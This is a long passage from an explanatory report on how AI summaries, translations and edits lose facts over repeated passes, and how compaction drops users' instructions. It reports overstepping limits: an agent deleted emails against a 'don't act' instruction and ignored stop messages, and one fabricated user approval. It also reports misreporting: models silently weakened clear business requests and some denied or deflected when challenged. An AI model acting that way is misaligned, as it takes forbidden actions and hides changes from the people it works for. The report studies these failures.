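Ghafouri and Ferrara then gave people either the original texts or the versions from the end of the chains, with about 200 participants for each type of content. Readers of the original library article answered four factual questions with 81% accuracy, compared with 42% for readers of the version from the end of the chain.

The loss was very uneven. Of those who read the late version, 88% knew what share of residents supported the project and 78% knew how much the city would spend. Only 2% knew how many jobs it would create, and 1% could name the councillor who had voted against it. In a company, a board might similarly know a project's budget but not which director objected.

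These readers did notice that something was missing, and rated the sufficiency of the article's information at 2.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.5 for the original.

The finding that people trusted the processed text more comes from the sweetener experiment. Readers rated the credibility of the cautious original at 3.8 and its late version at 4.4. For the assertive original, credibility rose from 3.4 to 4.3. Ghafouri and Ferrara therefore combine findings about different texts when they summarise their results as showing that AI-transmitted text seems more credible and polished while conveying fewer facts. They published no ratings for polish and no credibility score for the library article.

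The sweetener originals were also deliberately extreme, so almost any rewrite towards ordinary prose might have made them more believable. Readers rated the processed text about a controversial campus speaker 4.5 for fairness to both sides, down from 6.5 for the original. A summary chain can probably make awkward writing more convincing, but these results don't show that readers generally prefer a text that has lost its facts.

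### Texts that settle

The library article stopped losing details at about nine. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, looked for similar stable states in other properties of texts. They gave six models 20 texts written by people and told them to rephrase each text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Each model then repeated the task on its own output for 50 steps. They ran five chains for every combination of model, text and task, or 1,800 in total.

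The researchers measured each text's length, reading difficulty, positivity and toxicity (rude or disrespectful language). They then fitted a line relating the value at the end of the chain to the value at the start:

final = a + s × initial

If s lies between −1 and 1, each further chain of the same kind brings every text closer to the value a/(1 − s). Perez and colleagues call this value an attractor and 1 − s its strength.

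Suppose a = 60 words and s = 0.4, so the attractor is 60/0.6 = 100 words. A 300-word text shrinks to 180 words after one 50-step chain and 132 after two, while a 50-word text grows to 80 and then 92. The difference in length between the two texts falls from 250 words to 40.

Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because random error in measuring the initial texts also pushes s below 1. As a better test, Perez and colleagues estimated the attractors from only the first ten steps and found that the estimates agreed well with the texts after 50 steps.

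Texts drifted least when models had to rephrase them without changing their meaning, and most when models could continue them freely. Instructions that leave little room for invention therefore slow the drift. Its direction also varied by model, with GPT-3.5 tending to shorten texts and GPT-4o-mini tending to lengthen them.

A model's first output was a poor guide to its later ones. When taking inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B produced less toxic language than Llama 3 8B after one step, but Llama's was much less toxic after nine steps. A company that tests assistants on single summaries could choose one that does badly when summaries are summarised repeatedly. But the four measures do not cover facts, so a text could keep the same length and tone while its content changed completely.

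### Texts that keep changing

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* measured factual accuracy directly. Its main experiments used 150 short documents from each of three collections (book summaries, film scripts and BBC news). Models translated each document into another language and back 100 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then split the results into individual claims and checked them against the original document.

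One article originally described a lorry driver who was fined after a load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, it said that a bus had received a $50,000 fine because of a falling rock. After 100 rounds, it said that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after an accident and an explosion. The figure remained in every round, so a check for missing numbers would not have caught its change from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation.

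Translation chains through French, German or Dutch lost little, while Thai caused the fastest decline. In the most complex chains, which used two models and four other languages, only about 5% of the claims were still accurate by the tenth round. Each round involved five translations, so the text had been rewritten 50 times by then.

The same study asked models to rephrase 30 news articles 100 times while preserving the full meaning, which is closer to office work. The wording changed quickly, while accuracy declined more steadily. Unlike the library chains, these chains showed no clear sign of settling by the end. Chains that alternated between models generally did worse than chains with one model. This matters for an organisation whose departments use different assistants, though the models tested were small.

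Two remedies helped, each tested with Llama 3.1 8B on 30 articles. One was setting the temperature close to zero. Accuracy then fell slightly in the first two rounds of translation through French and held steady afterwards, whereas at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. One likely reason is that a model with almost no randomness gives the same output for the same input, so once a text comes back unchanged, it will stay unchanged in later rounds. Any errors from the first two rounds will stay in it too.

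The other remedy was a stricter prompt that told the model not to add, omit or change any detail. It preserved more of the original than a simple request to translate. This remedy can't be applied directly to summary chains, because a summary has to omit some detail.

All the models in this study had seven to nine billion parameters, so they are far weaker than current office assistants. The slab and explosion examples show how errors can build on each other, but they are weak evidence of how often a current model would make such mistakes.

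### People in the chain, and the wording of the request

Office chains usually include people. For *Who Remembers What?*, Acharjee, Aich and colleagues (2025) built 700 five-step chains, some with only people, some with only models and some with both. Five steps is also much closer to office practice than 100. In the mixed chains, the order of people and models mattered. When a person wrote a summary and a model then refined it, the final text tended to preserve the meaning well.

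Acharjee and colleagues take this as a sign that models can improve on human summaries. A model given only the human summary can't restore what the person left out, so any improvement must come from clearer wording or reasonable guesses. Still, it makes sense for a person to write the first summary, because someone who knows the subject then decides what matters and the model only has to express it. At the pump company, the engineer could write the five lines for the board and have an AI assistant tidy them up.

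The wording of the instruction also affects how quickly a message changes. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of studies that use language models to simulate human societies, repeated an earlier telephone game with 15 AI agents. The original researchers had told each agent to pass on the message "as accurately as possible". When the audit team removed that phrase, the messages drifted from the original significantly faster.

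The audit found no statistically significant difference between giving agents no instruction about accuracy and telling them to be as inaccurate as possible. The p-value of 0.079 is too close to the usual 0.05 threshold to conclude that the two conditions were the same.

*The PIMMUR Principles* treats the phrase as a flaw because the original study drew conclusions about how people spread rumours. The result is encouraging for offices, since anyone can add a few words to a request. But the agents only had to relay a message. When models had to shorten medical abstracts, as described earlier, a request for accuracy made most of them overgeneralise more. The phrase may therefore help when a model can keep every detail, but do little when it has to leave some out.

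The audit also found that current models could identify the experiment behind a prompt in 65.2% of cases. A request to pass a message to the next AI agent seems easy to recognise as a telephone game, and a model that recognises it may not behave as it would with a real report.

### Summaries of summaries of long documents

Most of the chains above translate or rephrase. The library chains are among those closer to summarising, but they used a single short article. The experiments described below directly test summaries made from summaries, using court files, books, planted facts and an assistant's notes about its user. None of them followed a business report through a company, so they don't show how much is lost over two or three rounds of ordinary office summarising.

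The most thorough research concerns hierarchical summarisation, a method for documents too long for a model to read at once. The software splits the document into pieces and has a model summarise each one, then merge neighbouring summaries until one is left. The final text is therefore a summary of summaries, even if the user asked for only one summary.

Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tested this on 151 sets of US federal court documents and 194 books. Each was more than 100,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). An average set of court documents made about 20 pieces of 8,000 tokens.

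The table shows results for Llama 3.1 70B on two scores out of 100. "Expert match" measures how well the summary's facts agree with those in an expert's summary, and "source support" is an automatic estimate of how far the document supports the summary.

| How the model made the summary | Court files: expert match | Court files: source support | Books: expert match | Books: source support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
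| In one pass | 41.5 | 77.6 | 35.2 | 57.9 |
| By merging summaries | 48.2 | 76.3 | 42.2 | 57.8 |
| By merging summaries, with key source sentences alongside | 49.7 | 79.0 | 45.6 | 58.5 |
| By merging key source sentences only | 42.7 | 79.9 | 23.5 | 59.7 |

Merged summaries matched the experts better than summaries made in one pass. The data processing inequality allows this, because it limits what a summary could contain, not how well a model reads. A model may overlook a lot when it reads a whole book at once, so reading in pieces can preserve more detail than merging loses. The comparison is also slightly biased against single-pass summaries, because the model could take in only 128,000 tokens and the average court file had 156,000. Newer models can read much longer documents, which should reduce the advantage of merging.

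Merging hardly changed source support with the 70B model. With the smaller 8B version, merging reduced it from 79.3 to 72.9 on court files and from 60.7 to 55.8 on books, so weaker models seem to lose more source support with each extra step.

Putting sentences from the source next to the summaries at each merge improved all four scores a little. The inequality may explain this, because the model was no longer limited to what earlier summaries kept. Using the source sentences alone worked badly, especially for books, where the model focused on minor scenes and casual dialogue. Source support stayed high, probably because the model worked directly from the book's sentences, but the summaries missed much of the plot.

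Ou and Lapata also checked the claims in summaries of one novel by hand. They found 59.1% fully correct with ordinary merging, 60.0% with a single pass and 72.7% with merging plus source sentences. The percentages for the two merging methods are consistent with 22 claims per summary, which would mean that adding source sentences produced three more fully correct claims. This improvement agrees with the expert-match scores but adds little support to them. The summary made from source sentences alone did worst, with only 48.8% of its claims fully correct and 23.3% contradicting the book, so a high source support score does not guarantee accuracy.

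Whether layered summaries help also depends on the question. *DTCRS* (2026) tested systems that answer questions from a tree of summaries. The summaries helped with broad questions that draw on several parts of a document. They gave no advantage on yes-or-no questions or questions answered by a specific passage, and sometimes made those answers worse. A director could reasonably ask such a system what went wrong with the seals in general, but should check the report to find out whether the supplier changed the seal during the test.

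### Summaries that someone keeps rewriting

New material keeps arriving in a rolling digest, unlike in a one-way chain. Colaco and Lahjouji had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, read a long document containing 12 facts, one piece at a time. In one version, the model regularly replaced its notes with a new summary. In the other, it kept every piece in an archive and looked up the relevant one when asked a question.

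The model recalled about 95% of the 12 facts when it had the archive, but only 33% to 56% (four to seven facts) when it relied on repeated summaries. It recalled the fewest when it summarised most often.

This is direct evidence that overwriting notes loses facts, but the comparison favoured the archive. It kept the source, and what to read from it was chosen after the question was known. Colaco and Lahjouji's theory also predicts that errors grow faster and faster as summaries accumulate. Their results don't clearly show this, because the model lost roughly half the facts at every frequency they tried. They expect the pattern to hold for larger models, but tested only this very small one.

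A newer model can lose facts in a rolling summary too. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) tracks one fact, a user's loyalty to a skincare brand, through a summary that GPT-6 Luna repeatedly rewrote. At session 8, the summary was 340 words long and the brand appeared at word 136. By session 30, the summary was 1,255 words long and the brand appeared at word 1,164.

The next five rewrites were all over the word limit, and the software cut between 159 and 630 words from the end of each. The brand disappeared, and at session 50 the only line left about skincare concerned the user's niece.

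The model kept the fact almost word for word through 22 sessions, then lost it because of its position in the text. This is only one example, but it is very different from a steady loss of 40% at each step. A team that keeps a running digest with a page limit could lose an old caveat in the same way, even if no assistant judged it unimportant.

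## How errors build up when AI repeatedly edits one document

A summary is supposed to leave things out, but edits to some documents should preserve every detail. For example, an employee at the pump company might ask an AI assistant to sort the log of seal tests by temperature, split it by batch a month later, and then merge it again for an auditor. None of these tasks involves changing a test result, so any result that differs at the end is an error.

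Such errors are hard to count because, after several edits, nobody has a correct version of the rearranged log to compare with the model's. Making one by hand would take more time than the assistant saved. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoids this problem by having models undo their own edits. Microsoft Research published the test, DELEGATE-52, in April 2026.

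### Edits that a model has to undo

One of the test documents is an accounting ledger from Hack Club, a non-profit. The model first splits the ledger into a separate file for each category of expense. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, it merges the files into one ledger in date order. If both edits were perfect, the result would match the original. If a $40 payment comes back as $400, or is missing, the model must have introduced the error.

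An edit and its inverse make one round trip, which counts as two interactions. The next round trip starts from the ledger the model returned, errors included, and uses a different edit, such as converting the amounts to euros and back. The main test has ten round trips, or 20 interactions. After each one, the researchers compare the result with the original:

score after k interactions = sim(original, document after k/2 round trips)

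Here sim measures similarity from 0 to 1 and is usually given as a percentage. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate scoring program for each kind of document. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps count for 40% each and the tips for 20%. Rewriting 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g does. A score of 75% means that the document has lost a quarter of its points on a scale designed for its type, not that a quarter of its sentences are wrong.

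They also tried using GPT-5.4 to judge how well a document had survived. Among pairs of similar length, its ratings correlated with the scoring programs' results at only 0.47, and models used this way tended to overrate damaged documents that still looked like the original. Pasting two versions into a chatbot and asking whether anything important has changed is therefore a weak check.

A model could get a perfect score on this test by returning the document untouched, but this rarely happened. A judge model classified 93.8% of 12,409 edits as genuine attempts at all or part of the task. But 16.7% were only partial attempts, which are probably easier to undo, so the scores may be slightly too high.

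The method also can't show whether an edit or its reversal caused the damage. It excludes edits that have no exact inverse, such as making a letter friendlier, and these make up much of office editing.

### How much the models lost

DELEGATE-52 contains 310 work environments from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (up to about 3,800 English words) and usually five to ten edits. After 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 71.5%. The average loss was 25% for these three models and 50% for all 19 models tested. The weakest, GPT-5 Nano, lost 90%.

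Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98% after 20 interactions. Python code was the only field in which most models (17 of 19) met this standard. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, met it in 11 of the 52 fields.

Ordinary prose degraded more than code. In single round trips with GPT-5.2, scores averaged 97.3% for science and engineering files and 89.9% for everyday documents. Repetitive documents lost less and documents in natural language lost more, though each effect was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The seal log, with its regular rows, is probably safer than the audit report on Supplier B. Splitting, merging and categorizing content did slightly more damage than changing individual words or phrases.

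To study length, the researchers cut documents from five fields to different sizes and had GPT-5.4 edit them. After one round trip, documents of 1,000 tokens scored 97.3% and documents of 10,000 tokens scored 90.1%. After ten, the scores were 91.4% and 59.9%, so the gap had grown from 7 points to 31. If each document kept losing the same share of its score at every round trip, the gap would grow to 41 points, so the widening needs no special explanation, though Laban and colleagues describe it as size and repetition multiplying each other's effects. The widening still matters in practice, because 10,000 tokens is only about 7,500 words and many office reports are longer.

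The main test also gave the models 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that they didn't need, such as the non-profit's reimbursement policy. Removing these files barely changed GPT-5.4's score after one round trip (94.3% to 94.7%), but raised it from 71.5% to 77.8% after ten. Attaching a whole project folder to every request could therefore cause errors that a quick trial wouldn't reveal.

### A few large failures

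GPT-5.4's average loss was 28.5%, and most of the damage came from a few bad round trips rather than from small losses in every edit. Laban and colleagues count a drop of at least ten points in a single round trip as a critical failure. Such failures caused 81% of the total drop for GPT-5.4, 86% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 97% for the weakest model. In other round trips, the document often came back almost perfect.

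For GPT-5.4, 55.2% of runs had at least one critical failure within 20 interactions. These failures lowered the average score across all runs by 26.4 points, so the affected runs lost an average of about 48 points (26.4 / 0.552). Few documents scored near the overall average, because many lost little and others lost around half their score, usually in one or two steps. The better models still had critical failures, but later and less often.

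This makes a short trial misleading. Suppose the pump company tests GPT-5.4 on one document with one round trip. Only 13.9% of first round trips had a critical failure, so the trial would look fine about six times in seven. But over ten round trips, more than half of the documents would be badly damaged at some point. A person who reviews every edit is much more likely to catch the bad one than someone who checks an occasional sample.

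The ten-point threshold is based only on the size of the drop in score, so it can miss small errors with serious consequences. If a model changes one digit of a supplier's bank account number in a long register, the score barely falls, but the company may pay the wrong firm. Some large drops could also be easy to repair, such as when a formatting error makes part of a file unreadable to the scoring program.

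The type of damage also depends on the model. Laban and colleagues separated missing content from altered content by counting elements, such as ledger entries, before and after each round trip. If 95 of a ledger's 100 entries come back and the score is 80%, they attribute five points of the loss to deletion and the other 15 to corruption, meaning entries that are present but wrong.

By this measure, deletion caused 70 to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22 to 27% for the two Claude 4.6 models. A clerk who counts the rows would therefore catch much of the damage done by the GPT models but little of the damage done by the Claude models. Counting understates deletion when a model drops one entry and invents another, because the total stays the same. In a separate analysis that labelled individual failures, deletion made up 28 to 43% for every model, so the difference between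 weak and strong models may be smaller than it appears from the count.

*Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026) may help explain why some errors are much larger than others. In the study, models copied meaningless text while replacing certain words according to a list of rules. They could lose their place in the text, apply a rule wrongly, or change a word that no rule covered. A model that loses its place can ruin everything after that point, while an unwanted word change affects only one spot. Models losing their place could therefore explain some of the critical failures in DELEGATE-52, although that test doesn't separate these causes.

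Kutomanov describes an earlier analysis by Dipankar Sarkar of answers in which GPT-4o mini had changed words it should have left alone. In 66% of those answers, the model had also made every requested replacement correctly. GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, and the analysis covered only answers whose line structure was intact. But the result is a good reason not to approve an edit just because it includes the requested change.

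### Why the loss slows down

The independent-loss model used earlier for chains of summaries also gives a prediction for repeated edits. GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% after one round trip. If it had kept the same share of the remainder each time, it would have had 0.943¹⁰ = 55.6% left after ten, but it kept 71.5%. The other AI models in the table also kept more than a constant rate of loss would predict.

| Model | After one round trip | Predicted after ten | Actual after ten |
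|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72.2% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55.0% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 55.6% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 30.8% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 41.1% | 48.3% |

GPT-5.4 lost 5.7% in its first round trip but less than 1% of what remained in its tenth. One reason is that most environments have fewer than ten edits, so later round trips repeat earlier ones, and a document that has already survived an edit tends to survive it again. When Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 repeat a single edit and its inverse ten times, it kept about 87% (87.1% in their table, 88.5% in their text), compared with 67% when the edits varied. After one round trip, the two results had been almost the same.

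Differences between documents would also slow the average loss. Suppose half the documents never lose anything and the other half lose 11.4% at every round trip. The average after one round trip is again 94.3%, but after ten it is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.886¹⁰ = 64.9%

In this example, the fragile documents lose a lot early and have less left to lose later, while the robust ones keep the average higher. The model's editing has not improved.

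Scores also rise occasionally. GPT-5.4's individual drops added up to an average of 32.7 points per run, but its final score was 28.5 points below perfect, so it regained about four points.

So the loss from one round trip overstates the long-run rate of loss in this test. But the damage continued when the researchers went on to 100 interactions. GPT-5.4's score fell by 27 points in the first 20 interactions and another 14 in the next 80, to 58.7%. None of the four models' scores levelled off in that experiment, whereas the number of details in the library article settled at about nine when a model kept summarising it. Laban and colleagues expect ten different edits to do more harm than the partly repeated edits they tested. An office that keeps making new kinds of edits to the same file may therefore see losses closer to the constant-loss prediction than those in the test.

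One round trip isn't enough to tell which model will score best after many. GPT-5 scored slightly higher than Kimi K2.5 at first but finished almost 16 points lower.

### Better tools and deployed systems

In the main test, a model had to write out the whole document again with every edit, including the parts that shouldn't change. This is an unnatural way to work, since someone correcting a date in Word changes only the date.

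Laban and colleagues therefore repeated the test with four models that could read, write and delete files and run Python code. Scores fell by about six points on average, and GPT-5.4's fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. The models often didn't use the tools for precise changes. GPT-5.4 edited by running code alone in 45% of cases and by writing out files in 49%. GPT-5.2 used code alone in 39% of cases, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 did so in only 15% and 10%.

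In a Hacker News discussion of the paper *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, the user simonw objected that this setup was "just round-tripping with an extra step". Modern coding assistants have commands that replace or insert one passage without touching the rest, and the test setup had none. The objection is fair for small edits but less convincing for the edits in DELEGATE-52, because splitting a ledger by category means deciding where every entry belongs, and a model could have written a Python script to move entries exactly.

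Later research suggests that the choice of tools matters a lot. In *DocOps*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models 210 tasks with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files, and checked both the requested change and the parts that should have stayed the same. GPT-5.5 passed 13.8% of the tasks with a fixed set of document commands, but 67.1% in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In Codex, it could write and run its own scripts and had written guidance for each file type. Without the guidance, it still passed 64.8%, so most of the gain came from Codex itself.

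These percentages aren't comparable with the DELEGATE-52 scores. A DocOps task fails if any required check fails, and each task starts with a fresh file, so errors can't accumulate between tasks. Even so, the best setup failed on a third of the tasks. Jiang and colleagues found that models often broke formulas and tables or turned structured content into plain text. A spreadsheet damaged this way can look fine but give the wrong total once someone changes a number.

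Another approach is to restrict what the model may change. In *RevGuard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that sets a contract before each edit. The contract states which files the model may change, how many lines it may alter and which passages must stay word for word. They tested three small models on documents in LaTeX, a typesetting format, and planted faults during the edits. They ran each method about 180 times.

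| How the model edited | Tasks completed | Planted faults that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the whole file | 4% | 0 |
| Replacing passages, no contract | 26% | 132 |
| Replacing passages, with a check that the text hadn't changed | 32% | 120 |
| Editing under a contract | 89% | 0 |
| Editing under a contract that a second model reviewed | 84% | 0 |

Replacing only one passage at a time, as simonw recommends, was therefore not enough when something else went wrong in the file. The contracts did much better, but Chen and colleagues planted faults of a kind contracts can block. Contracts can't be used to check whether the new text is true, and they are far better suited to a two-line edit than to reorganising the whole seal log.

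A milder version of the same trade-off appears when AI edits slides. *EditPPT* (2026) reports that limiting a model to a fixed set of tools on selected objects cut the over-editing rate to 0.30%, from 0.88% with the coding assistant Claude Code, though Claude Code followed the instructions slightly better.

Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), posted on 15 May, warns against reading too much into DELEGATE-52. It describes the benchmark as a stress test of work in which people do little checking between steps, and notes that the tools were simplified and that the study didn't measure whether users completed their tasks or were satisfied. The post reports a loss of 19 to 34% for strong models, which matches the five best in the paper, and under 1% for Python.

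Microsoft Research says deployed systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks and specialised tools. The DocOps results make this plausible, but the post gives no figures for any deployed product. Microsoft sells Copilot, so it is well placed to produce some.

### Newer models

Models improved quickly on this test. GPT-4o scored 14.7% after 20 interactions and GPT-5.4 scored 71.5%, though the versions Laban and colleagues used are only 16 months apart. Developers have since released stronger models, which probably lose less, but there seem to be no published DELEGATE-52 scores for them. The 25% figure is best read as a result for the leading models of early 2026.

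Some of the newest models also change documents in a way that better copying wouldn't fix. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful, clear business requests, such as drafting payment terms the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often each model weakened or altered the instructions without mentioning it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%, including GPT-6.2 Sol at 12.4%.

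These rates come from single requests, so they don't show what happens over 20 edits. A lawyer might welcome some of the changes, but an employee who doesn't know about a change can't decide whether to keep it. AlShikh, who already knew what Claude had changed, challenged it on 65 edits over four turns of conversation. Claude acknowledged substituting its own judgment in about three quarters of the cases. In a fifth, it deflected, denied the edit or kept its caveats.

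## How AI assistants lose instructions when they summarise their own history

An employee may edit the seal log with an AI assistant for several weeks in one long conversation. The assistant eventually has to save space by replacing the earlier conversation history with a summary, a process called compaction. Compaction can remove instructions that the user stated clearly, so it is a different problem from constraints the user never mentioned.

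### What happens during compaction

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) describe in *Context Compaction Theory* what most assistants do when a conversation approaches that limit. The software asks the model to summarise the whole history, then replaces the history with the summary. When the conversation fills the context window again, the model summarises the old summary together with everything that came after it.

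The software often keeps the full history in storage, but the model no longer reads it. Tirmazi and colleagues attribute this to cost. They calculate that, at Claude Fable 5's prices, summarising an 800,000-token history afresh for every message would cost $8 for reading the history and $5 for writing a 100,000-token summary, which would take about 26 minutes to write. But the summaries in the tests below were mostly under 1,000 tokens, which take seconds to write, so reading would be the main expense.

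The coding assistants Codex and Gemini CLI rely on such summaries, while Claude Code first tries steps that need less computation, such as shortening long outputs. General chat tools also summarise their history. Anthropic says the Claude app summarises earlier messages for paying users who have code execution switched on. Dartmouth's *Chat Compaction* describes a university chat tool in which users can view and edit the summary.

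Codex displays a warning that long conversations and repeated compaction can make the model less accurate. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reported that internal tests had confirmed this and that the company had changed Codex to avoid summaries of summaries. Tirmazi and colleagues examined a later version and still describe each compaction as building on the last. Anthropic says that users of the Claude app may only notice Claude "organizing its thoughts". This gives them little reason to suspect that an instruction has been lost.

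Suppose the purchasing officer asks an assistant on Monday to collect quotes for seals, and adds, "Don't email any supplier until I've approved the draft." The assistant saves the quotes in a spreadsheet. On Thursday it compacts the conversation, and the summary correctly notes that three suppliers haven't replied. If the summary omits a price, the assistant can look it up in the spreadsheet. But the approval rule was only in Monday's message, so if the summary omits that, the assistant may well email the three suppliers without approval.

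### The inbox incident

Something similar seems to have happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta. Yue asked OpenClaw, an AI agent, to suggest emails to archive or delete and not to act until told to, but it started deleting emails. Fortune (2026) quotes Yue's post about being unable to stop it by phone and running to the computer.

In a post that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Yue wrote that the inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that "it lost my original instruction". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* gives the same explanation and attributes it to Yue. Nobody seems to have published the summary, so the explanation rests on one person's account, though a well-informed one. The lost instruction also can't explain everything, because the agent carried on after Yue had sent several messages telling it to stop.

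Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with 460 emails and an agent running gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. They asked the agent to suggest deletions and added "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted nothing before compaction. The researchers then continued each of 20 compacted sessions five times, with a message such as "Keep going." The agent deleted emails in 30 of the 100 continuations.

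Five of the 20 summaries kept the instruction. Each summary was used for five continuations, so 25 of the 100 continuations had the instruction and 75 did not. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 continuations without the instruction (37%) and in two of the 25 with it (8%). Losing the instruction seems to have made deletion more likely, although 20 summaries is a small sample.

Wang and colleagues also tried repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction. The agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 continuations. In one, it wrote text resembling the user's approval and then acted on it.

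### How often instructions survive

Wang and colleagues call such an instruction a side constraint. They define it as a requirement or preference from the user that governs how the assistant carries out a task and still applies later in the session. Removing it leaves the task the same but changes which ways of doing it are acceptable. They sort side constraints into five types:

- Action: what the assistant may do, such as drafting emails but not sending them.
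- Information: what it may reveal or pass on, such as keeping a phone number out of files.
- Process: how it should work, such as searching the web before answering.
- Preference: which of several acceptable answers to choose, such as metric units.
- Output: the form of the reply, such as bullet points only.

To measure how many such instructions remain after summarisation, the researchers added 15 of them, one at a time, to the start of 50 long histories, which gave 750 test cases for each kind of history. Most histories were about 100,000 tokens long. For GPT-5.4-mini, they used 300 cases with histories of 220,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of instructions that were still in the summary.

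| Model that wrote the summary | Prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | Anthropic's | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Anthropic's | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Anthropic's | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenClaw's | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Anthropic's | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenClaw's | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

Wang and colleagues give an overall average of 17%, but that includes two methods that don't write summaries and kept almost nothing. The six rows above average about 23%.

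OpenClaw's prompt has a heading for constraints and preferences, which probably explains why it did so much better on tool use and research. The heading didn't help with chat. Each chat history joined about 128 separate conversations, so it changed subject more often than most office conversations do. A summariser could reasonably treat an instruction from the first conversation as out of date, even though the instruction began with "For the rest of this session".

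AI assistants are most likely to lose the earliest instructions when they summarise their history. With OpenClaw's prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of instructions from the start of the tool-use histories, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message. In histories of only 10,000 tokens, the better summarisers kept around 90%. Calling the instruction important or repeating it helped somewhat.

Keeping the full history wouldn't solve the problem either, at least for this model. Wang and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b to choose between two responses, one of which broke the instruction. In the tool-use histories, it chose correctly 46% of the time with no instruction, 65% with the instruction at the start of the full history, and 61% with only its own OpenClaw-style summary. When the instruction was added after a summary, it chose correctly 98% of the time. So the model already missed many old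 instructions before compaction, which made this slightly worse.

The researchers also tested 126 constraints that programmers had written in real bug reports and feature requests. No method kept more than 28.6% of them. The model still chose the acceptable response 80 to 86% of the time afterwards, even with a method that had kept under 1% of the constraints. The rest of the history may have contained clues, or the acceptable response may often have been the obvious one. A rule such as "don't email suppliers yet" would be harder to guess, because following up on a missing quote is normally sensible.

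### Rules that disappear while the work goes well

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied stronger models on longer tasks. In one task, an agent had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no implementation derived from the original. The prompt for each summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but on average 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first summary, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth.

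This is slower than the independent-loss model used earlier for summary chains would predict. If each compaction kept every remaining rule with the same probability as the first, the expected number left after ten would be

3 × (1 − 0.92/3)¹⁰ = 0.08

In fact, about 1.07 of the three rules were left. Differences between models probably explain much of this, similar to how differences between documents can slow the average loss in repeated editing. Across all their summaries, GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules, GPT-5.4 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 0.51.

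Even the rise from 0.92 to 1.93 may partly reflect a change in the mix of models. When the software compacted at 160,000 tokens, Claude compacted about five times per run across the study's tasks, GPT-5.4 15 times and GPT-5.3-Codex 28 times. The averages for later compactions therefore probably come mostly from the two GPT models, which also lost more rules at the start.

Task scores hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whether the software compacted their history early and often or late and rarely. With early compaction, the older GPT-5.3-Codex did score lower on one of the three benchmarks, falling from about 0.60 to 0.38. Salle and colleagues attribute the stable scores to the agents' files, because an agent can reread its own code to find out what it has built. But the rules were only in the first message, so a manager who judges an assistant by its finished work could miss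 their loss.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions in which people worked with a coding assistant. Of the 269 instructions that still applied when the assistant compacted the conversation, the next summary kept 81%. The summaries dropped 6.2% of the descriptions of what to build, compared with 35.9% of the instructions on how to work and 36.8% of those on what to leave alone. In the purchasing officer's case, a summary would be more likely to drop "don't email any supplier yet" than "compare delivery times".

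The 81% retention rate is much higher than most of Wang and colleagues' results, and probably closer to what users of a good current assistant would see after one compaction. The instructions in the real sessions came from people's work and still mattered to it, while Wang and colleagues used smaller models and mostly inserted unrelated instructions into old histories. Both studies used AI judges to decide whether an instruction was kept. In the real sessions, a second, stricter judge put the loss at 24.5% instead of 19%.

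Nearly all of this evidence comes from coding agents and artificial conversations. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) comes closer to ordinary project work, with 20 project constraints spread through an 88-turn conversation. After three compactions, the model could recall 46% of them, or about nine. The lost constraints included a client's veto of a piece of software, the region where data-protection law required the system to run, and the contact person's name. The model went ahead with common defaults without mentioning any uncertainty.

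### Whether assistants then break the lost rules

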